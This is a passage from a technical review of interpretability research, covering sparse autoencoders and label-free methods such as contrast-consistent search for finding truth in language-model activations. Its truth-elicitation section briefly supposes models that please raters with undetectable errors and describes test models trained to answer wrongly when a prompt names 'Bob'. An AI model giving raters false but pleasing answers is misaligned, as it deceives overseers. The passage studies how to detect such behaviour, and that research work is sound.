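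Measuring the effect on the output, as in the formula for Var(y), is a better way to choose among components, but it can only test candidates that researchers have already proposed. If they use PCA or clustering to propose candidates, they may never test a feature with low variance. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the "streetlight effect", in which people search where the light is best. They recommend starting from a complete account of the system's behavior. In the easy-and-hard network, this would show that the strongest component cannot explain the answers about the hard feature, so something must be missing. For a large language model, even listing all the behavior that needs explaining would be a major task.

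## Sparse autoencoders and whether their features are the network's own

PCA cannot return more components than a layer has channels, and analysts usually use NMF to extract a few dozen parts at most. A language model has to represent far more concepts than that, from the names of tennis players to the syntax of programming languages, in vectors of a few thousand numbers. Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

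### More features than dimensions

Researchers call this assumption the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j,\qquad m\gg n$$

Here x is an activation vector of n numbers, f_j is the direction that stands for feature j, and a_j is the amount of that feature in the input. The amounts are never negative and almost always zero.

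A two-dimensional example shows how superposition can work. Three features have the directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 2, the vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths, 2, 0 and 0. But if all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel and the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at the same time.

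PCA cannot find these features because it returns at most two components. If the features are equally common and equally strong, the variance is the same in every direction, so those two components are arbitrary. NMF does not apply because some of the numbers are negative. k-means would find the features, but only if no two are active together.

The example also suggests why single channels are hard to interpret. The first channel responds to all three features, which are unrelated.

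### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes a list z of m feature activations from x, and the decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of m learned directions:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j d_j$$

The directions d_j are the columns of the decoder's table of weights and make up the dictionary. In language models, m is typically 16 to 64 times n. The function σ is often ReLU. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

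$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each activation, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Other designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild the activations several times, using a larger portion of its dictionary each time.

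The directions a sparse autoencoder learns need not be at right angles, unlike principal components, and there can be more of them than channels. They can also contain negative numbers, unlike NMF's parts, so the method also works on vision transformers. Training in small batches makes very large collections of descriptors manageable. *Archetypal SAE* reports that, on patches from DINOv2, a TopK autoencoder explained 89.5% of the variance, while two variants of NMF that accept negative activations explained 67.4% and 55.5%. A closer fit is useful, but it does not by itself show that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

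### Single-concept units in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a clear success with images. The researchers trained autoencoders on CLIP and scored how narrowly each unit responds. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by DINOv2, weighted toward pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit.

In each of five CLIP layers, the best original neuron scored 0.01. When a BatchTopK autoencoder had no more units than the layer, its best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and when it had 64 times as many units as the layer, its best unit scored 1.00. In a study with 1,000 questions, people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. Their answers matched the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two sets' scores were very far apart.

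The gap is partly due to how the score works. A unit active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, while a neuron somewhat active on every image is compared across unrelated pictures, which lowers its score. An intervention provides better evidence. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, receives CLIP's patch tokens as input. The researchers set one autoencoder unit to a chosen value at every patch, decoded the result and passed it to LLaVA. This made LLaVA mention the unit's concept or leave it out, without any change to LLaVA itself.

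Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many units could be used to steer the model. Only 10% to 15% were steerable, both among CLIP's own neurons and among the autoencoders' features. The autoencoders still provided thousands more steerable units because they had many more units overall. Suppressing selected features also made CLIP better at ignoring misleading words written on pictures.

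Sparse autoencoder features do not always match whole objects. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, show a feature from a vision-language model that marks a park bench but also some of the grass. They grouped image patches that were close together and attended to one another, then added penalties that favor features covering a whole group. At one layer, this raised the average overlap between features and coherent image regions from 0.516 to 0.594. But the penalties build in the assumption that a concept fills a region, so the improvement does not show that the network organizes its concepts that way.

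### Known features that training fails to find

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, then compared every true direction with the closest learned one.

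When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In real networks, some features are far more common than others. To reflect this, the researchers spread the feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. They found almost exclusively the most common features.

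With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Recovering the rest would therefore do little to reduce the average error, which is what the method minimizes. The share of features recovered thus understates how well the dictionaries describe typical inputs. However, variance explained was about the same for a dictionary with 43% of the true features as for one with 8%, so it does not indicate how many features a dictionary has recovered.

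### Autoencoders with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a control that complements Heap and colleagues' random-weights test. They kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomized part of the autoencoder. One version froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another froze the encoder's. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

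They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on variance explained, interpretability, probing and editing. To measure interpretability, they had a language model write and test descriptions of the features, much as Heap and colleagues did. For probing, they tested how well a simple classifier could recognize a property, such as a review's sentiment, from a single feature. For editing, they swapped feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checked whether the model changed the country while leaving other facts, such as the language, alone.

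| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version's directions are only partly random, because training can still change them substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, and a space of 2,304 dimensions contains many such directions to learn. The encoder was also free to learn. The near-tie therefore shows only that the tests cannot distinguish roughly correct directions from exact ones, not that random directions do as well as learned ones.

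The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse on most measures. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance, and their editing scores were mostly around 0.6. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. In probing, however, a completely random decoder matched the trained one at one sparsity level, with both scoring 0.70 where guessing would give 0.50. The dictionary had 73,728 entries, enough that some will line up with almost any property by chance, so a single feature that predicts sentiment is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found a sentiment feature of the model.

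Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests but do not conclude that autoencoders are useless. Clearly beating these baselines would be better evidence that a new design has learned something than a high score alone.

### One component that hides the others

Variance explained has another weakness when one direction dominates the activations. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few channels at a few positions, often the first word of a text. They help direct attention and depend little on what the text says. The high-norm patches of DINOv2 are similar. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

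To see the consequence, let w be that component's share of the variance. The squared error splits into a part along the component and a part at right angles to it, and so does the variance. If U stands for the fraction of variance left unexplained, then

$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reproduce the dominant component almost perfectly, because an error there would be very costly. With U_first close to zero,

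$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}$$

If w, the first component's share of the total variance, is 0.9, the error as a share of the remaining variance is ten times the reported error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 0.999, the factor was roughly 890. Autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Delisle and Tan checked the formula on nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

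The same component distorts judgments of which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start and looked for counterparts, meaning features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the originals. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

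One would expect the opposite, since the features a model depends on most should be the easiest to pin down. The explanation is that an autoencoder can build a single direction in endless ways. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction at right angles to it, and take the two features

$$d_+=0.5\,v+0.87\,u,\qquad d_-=0.5\,v-0.87\,u$$

Their sum is exactly v because the parts along u cancel. Another run can use a different u and also recover v exactly. The features from the two runs may then have a similarity of only 0.25, so they do not count as the same.

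Removing one member of such a pair weakens the signal along v and leaves a large, uncanceled spurious signal along u. To test whether this spurious signal causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features that lie outside the dominant component. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average harm. The features seemed important largely because removing them adds to the activations a signal that the language model never produced.

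The remedy is to subtract the dominant component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back afterward, since the language model needs it. The table shows the percentage of features with a counterpart in another run:

| Model | Share of variance in first component | Top 50, before | Top 50, after | All features, before | All features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
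| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

Agreement about the most important features rose sharply wherever it had been low. The error outside the dominant component also fell, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Excluding from the ranking any features that partly align with the component raised agreement about as much and required no new training.

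The sparsity rule is part of the cause. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate. An L1 penalty discourages total activation, so it disfavors the pair above, which needs twice as much as a single feature that points along v. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, agreement on the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%.

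Not every published dictionary has this problem. Rescaling each activation vector before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, mostly avoids it. Image networks can have it too. In DINOv2's base model, the first component held 96.2% of the variance among patches, and an autoencoder with a total error of 1.3% had an error of 34.3% on the remaining variance. Adding registers to the network nearly closed the gap between the two errors, but subtracting the component before training the autoencoder lowered the second error only to 33.3%.

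### Disagreement between runs

The last two columns of the table show that even without the dominant component, between 32% and 56% of all features in these models have no counterpart when only the random seed changes.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of those runs. Many features had a match in nearly every run, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

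The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones. Removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

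Delisle and Tan also found that, across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more reproducible, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. Their finding that the most important features were the least reproducible seems to contradict this, but it concerns only the top 50 out of thousands. The overall trend is somewhat reassuring for anyone who studies typical features, but researchers who want to explain a model's behavior usually start with the most important ones, which were the least reproducible.

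Limiting which directions an autoencoder may learn can make it more stable across training runs. *Archetypal SAE* requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. In practice, it averages 32,000 k-means centers instead of individual activation vectors, and a relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between the features of two runs under the best possible pairing. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.93 and an ordinary TopK autoencoder 0.54, while both explained about 89% of the variance.

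Part of this agreement may come from the setup. *Ablating Archetypes* points out that in the published pseudocode, all runs that use the same centers also start from the same dictionary. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the features are correct, since a method could return the same wrong dictionary every time. Some evidence for the method doesn't depend on this agreement. The researchers made collages of four objects each and checked whether single features could indicate which objects were present. The archetypal versions were right about 95% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for ordinary autoencoders.

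### When only one answer fits

Disagreement between runs might mean that training often fails to find the right dictionary, or that no single right dictionary exists. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one version of it fits the data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) applies this idea to concepts and gives an example with two states.

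Suppose a network's activation takes only two values, u and v, each half the time. One explanation is that there are two hidden concepts, a and b. Concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3. Concept b occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Then u appears with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as observed. Another explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, c and d, where c always produces u and d always produces v.

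| Activation seen | Under the first explanation | Under the second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| u | Certainly a | Certainly c |
| v | a or b, equally likely | Certainly d |

Both explanations predict exactly the same activations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But they differ in what observing v means. Renaming the concepts does not remove this difference, because v is ambiguous under only one of the explanations.

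We need further assumptions to settle whether the features are the network's own. Squires and Ravikumar show that a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if three conditions hold. Every activation must be an exact weighted sum of at most s dictionary directions, all combinations of s concepts must be able to occur, and no direction in any set of 2s may be a weighted sum of the others. If an activation had two different descriptions with s directions each, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of up to 2s directions equal to zero, which the last condition rules out.

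Ordinary autoencoders don't enforce these conditions. For the dominant component, for example, the features d₊ and d₋ are always active together, so we can't tell from the data what either would do alone.

Training may not find the correct dictionary even when it is unique. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, any 100 of the random directions are linearly independent, and inputs with more than 50 active features are extremely rare. The dictionary is therefore unique for practical purposes, yet three of the four autoencoder designs missed most of it.

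Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a sufficiently varied set of activations has an exact sparse dictionary, any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also prove that, under further assumptions, an autoencoder too small to represent all the features still recovers the most common ones. Larger autoencoders should then recover the same features as smaller ones, along with rarer features.

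They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%. Some broad features, such as one for words that begin with "a", faded in medium-sized dictionaries as they split into narrower ones, then returned in the largest. This is good evidence that much of a dictionary does not depend on its size or on the exact training texts, but it does not prove that the recurring features belong to the network. Common regularities of language would also recur, and autoencoders can find those even in random models.

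### Concepts that lie on curves

The arguments so far treat a feature as a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are instead curved surfaces, or manifolds. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, ages and colors also form smooth shapes. The model appears to use these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday", the model's predictions also shifted gradually.

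The three directions from the superposition example show why curves cause disagreement. Suppose the activations fill a circle in the plane. The directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild every point on the circle, using at most two at a time, and so can the directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Neither dictionary is sparser or more accurate, but the closest pair between them has a similarity of only 0.5, so two runs that learned them would seem to have nothing in common. If the activations instead lay along the three original lines, only the first dictionary could rebuild each activation with a single feature.

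An autoencoder can represent a surface with a small group of features that together span it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also tile the surface, so that each feature covers one patch. Dilution falls between these two, with many overlapping features but no compact group that accounts for the whole surface. Five autoencoder designs trained on Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. On the surface for years, some features followed the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others followed the decade.

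If this account is right, many unstable features are pieces of something real, and the mistake is treating each piece as a concept. Consistent with this account, Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the space they spanned together was similar from run to run. However, that space had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so some similarity is not surprising.

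This account does not explain every failure. The true features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues were straight directions, and three autoencoder designs still missed most of them. The dominant component that Delisle and Tan studied is also a straight line, but different runs split it in different ways because TopK did not favor the simple solution.

It also means researchers should look for groups of features rather than single features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features, without using labels, by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another. The groups included known surfaces for temperature, color and political leaning, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Similarity between the features' directions was a poor guide to these groups. The researchers regard this grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several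 things blur the pattern. A more direct test of their account would be to group the features of two separate runs this way and check whether the groups trace the same curves even where the individual features differ.

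## Searching for truth in language models without labels

The methods described so far find many concepts, which people then have to name. A label-free method can also search for one particular concept if that concept has a recognizable structure. Truth seems to have one, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Searching for truth inside a language model would be useful because its outputs aren't always true. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors they can't detect. In either case, the model's activations may still contain the correct answer. Human labels are a poor guide in such cases because they reflect what people believe, which may be wrong.

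### Contrast pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record its hidden states at the last token, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" descriptors from each x⁺ and the average of all the "No" descriptors from each x⁻. They expect the remaining difference to mainly reflect truth.

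Their simpler method takes the first principal component of the differences x⁺ − x⁻ and answers each question according to the sign of its score. The other, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on the individual descriptors. The probe computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two texts, training minimizes the average of

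$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Three pairs show how the terms work together:

| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
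| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by always answering 0.5.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in the consistent pair leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS has the same sign problem as DDT. It can divide the questions into two groups but can't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so this choice depended on labels. They also describe how one could in principle make it without labels.

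### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten collections of questions about, for example, the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts and the endings of stories. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the collections:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8 |
| Asking directly, adjusted so that both answers are equally common | 67.2 |
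| First principal component of the differences | 70.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 83.7 |

This was a striking result in 2022 for a method that used neither labels nor the model's own answers. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points, about half that of the adjusted direct answers. But CCS was 12.5 points less accurate than the classifier trained with labels.

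In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not affect most of them, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have harmed the direct answers just by being unusual. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model was misled but still "knew" the answers.

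The principal-component method came within 1.1 points of CCS. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) argues that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the performance and the special loss for very little. There is a mathematical reason for the similar scores. If a and b are the projections of x⁺ and x⁻ onto some direction, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

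The left side is large when the projections are large, which makes a probe confident, and when they have opposite signs, which makes it consistent. Both methods therefore favor similar directions, but nothing in the formula is specific to truth.

### The objection: many features fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss can't single out knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions cats, with h = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss

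$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0$$

This probe answers "yes" to every question about cats and "no" to every other question, and no probe can have a lower loss.

A second proof covers less extreme probes. For any question, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value reverses the answer without changing the consistency term. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the term stays at 0.01. The confidence term also stays the same if it rewards probabilities near one as much as those near zero, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original loss. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers with the same loss.

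The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a weighted sum of activations can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the methods find in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and one text in each pair ended in "positive" and the other in "negative".

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. The label-free methods had classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The principal-component method and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS's results depended on the probe's random starting point, and in many of its 50 runs it identified the added word with 100%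 accuracy.

A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The researchers chose an opinion of the review at random and attributed it in the prompt to Alice, a character described as an expert. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, a single mention of her opinion did not have this effect, but repeating it several times produced a similar pattern.

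In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The principal-component method and k-means mostly remained correct. They also stayed accurate on this task when "Banana" or "Shed" was added, where the correct choice, not the added word, lay along the first principal component. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods find the most prominent feature, which may not be the correct answer.

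### How a shared word gets into the difference

Both texts of a pair end in the same added word, so one might expect the word to cancel in x⁺ − x⁻. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why it need not. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Suppose one direction has these values:

| Added word | Value with "positive" | Value with "negative" | Difference |
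|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The difference identifies the word perfectly. Subtracting the averages doesn't help, because the values in each column already average to zero. Since the two values in each pair are opposite, a probe along this direction is perfectly consistent.

Laurito and colleagues propose subtracting averages within groups of similar pairs. Among the "Banana" pairs, the "positive" value is always +1, so subtracting its average leaves zero. To form the groups without labels, they average the two descriptors of each pair and cluster the results. The average should keep the added word but not truth, since each pair contains one true and one false text. They also divide by the standard deviation within each group. With the model Mistral-7B, the accuracies were:

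| Method | Added words, before | Added words, after | Alice's opinion, before | Alice's opinion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

This is a real improvement, though it hardly changed the principal-component method's result for Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they couldn't reproduce the effect of the implicit opinion. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues later tried the correction on math problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt and found no appreciable gain (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

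### Adding constraints and examining more directions

Another possible remedy is to place more constraints on the direction. *VINC-S* (2024), from the research group EleutherAI, adds a term that favors giving paraphrases the same score, and an optional term that uses labeled examples. EleutherAI tested the method on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether they could distinguish true answers from false ones on harder questions with "Bob".

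The project measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a true statement ranks above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best settings averaged 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.611 for the principal-component method and 0.63 for a simple method that uses labels. EleutherAI describes the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful. Variance helped, but the term for consistency between a statement and its negation hurt performance.

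*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps explain why consistency alone achieves so little. On five collections where CCS worked well, it averaged 81% to 100% accuracy without the consistency term but only 60% to 70% without the confidence term. A probe can easily satisfy consistency along a direction in which the descriptors barely vary, because both probabilities are then close to 0.5. The confidence term steers the probe toward high-variance directions, and truth is often, but not always, represented along one of them.

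When Schouten and Bloem took descriptors from each statement's final period, the principal-component method scored only 51% on statements about cities, 56% on numerical comparisons and 53% on product reviews. In each case, a later component separated true from false with at least 92% accuracy. They therefore looked for directions along which a pair's two descriptors cancel unusually well relative to their overall variance. This raised the scores to 99%, 93% and 93%.

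Their approach also returns several directions, which can show that the pairs differ in more than one way. In COPA, a collection of questions about causes and effects, the strongest direction mostly tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Nobody had deliberately added the difference in pleasantness, so such distractions also occur outside artificial prompts.

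### Eliciting answers through coherence

More recent work often looks for coherence in the model's outputs instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels y₁ to yₙ that maximizes

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labeled examples})-I$$

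P is the probability that the model assigns to a label given the others, I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. ICM starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score U. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

ICM did as well as training on correct labels on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on judging solutions to school mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which did as well on average as one trained with human labels. But ICM did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. They had designed this task to be impossible by giving no hint of the preference in the prompt. The result shows that ICM can bring out only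 concepts that the model already associates with the task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, arguing that the pretrained model already contains the information that labels would supply. It proves that, within a certain class of methods, favoring labels that are coherent under the pretrained model maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Coherent labels can still be wrong, however. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) warns that such techniques may fail where human beliefs are prominent, consistent and wrong.

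Shrivastava and colleagues also show that the standard tests are fairly easy. When the task was to choose the better of two assistant responses, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored within a point of prompts with several correctly labeled ones. Training on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched training on correct labels, both on this task and on the mathematics problems. They had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, its label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

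Canavan and colleagues built harder tests for a range of methods, including CCS, the principal-component method and an alternative to ICM that needs less compute. Adding a professor's randomly chosen opinion to mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Changes in punctuation or tense usually had much less effect. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by whether they leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

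The mix of true and false examples can also affect results. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that the original experiments used balanced collections. If "yes" is correct for every question, all the "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting their average should remove information about truth along with information about the word. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, CCS and the principal-component method got worse when every training solution was correct. Surprisingly, they did not get worse when every solution was wrong, although the same argument applies.

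The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to mathematical claims, although the opinions had no objectively correct answer. Combining several probes, or adding labeled examples from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably. As of early 2026, label-free methods could match methods trained with labels on favorable datasets, but no known method handled all these difficulties. Such failures are hard to notice in practice because the methods are most needed where nobody knows the correct answers.

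### Separating true from false is not yet belief

A direction that perfectly separates true from false statements might still represent something other than truth, such as what most people believe or what an expert would say. These coincide with the truth on ordinary questions, so accuracy on those questions can't show which one the direction represents. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of people, because doing so helps predict what those people write. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

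The probes in the Alice experiment may not even have tracked her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word at the end of the text matched the word in her stated opinion.

The wording of the prompt can also change which direction a method finds. Laurito and colleagues tested claims that included common misconceptions, with and without an instruction to interpret them literally and avoid popular myths. The instruction raised the accuracy of the label-free principal-component method from 0.66 to 0.79. A classifier trained with labels scored 0.81 either way, so the information was available with both prompts. If the label-free method were detecting a fixed belief, the instruction should have made little difference.

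Schouten and Bloem explain that reading truth from a model's activations and changing it there may also require different directions. Suppose that true statements have the activations (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and that an unrelated feature adds s(1, 1) to either, where s varies from statement to statement. The direction (1, −1) separates them because the unrelated feature cancels, so true statements always score 1 and false ones −1. But turning a false statement's activations into a true one's requires moving them along (1, 0). Moving them along (1, −1) would also change the unrelated feature, since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

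If changing the activations along a direction changes a language model's answers, the model evidently relies on that direction, but the direction may not represent the model's own belief. It could instead represent what the writer of the text would say, which should also affect the answers because language models learn by predicting text.

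## Testing whether the network uses a concept that was found

To test whether a network's output depends on a pattern, researchers change the part of the activations that corresponds to that pattern, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the new output with the original.

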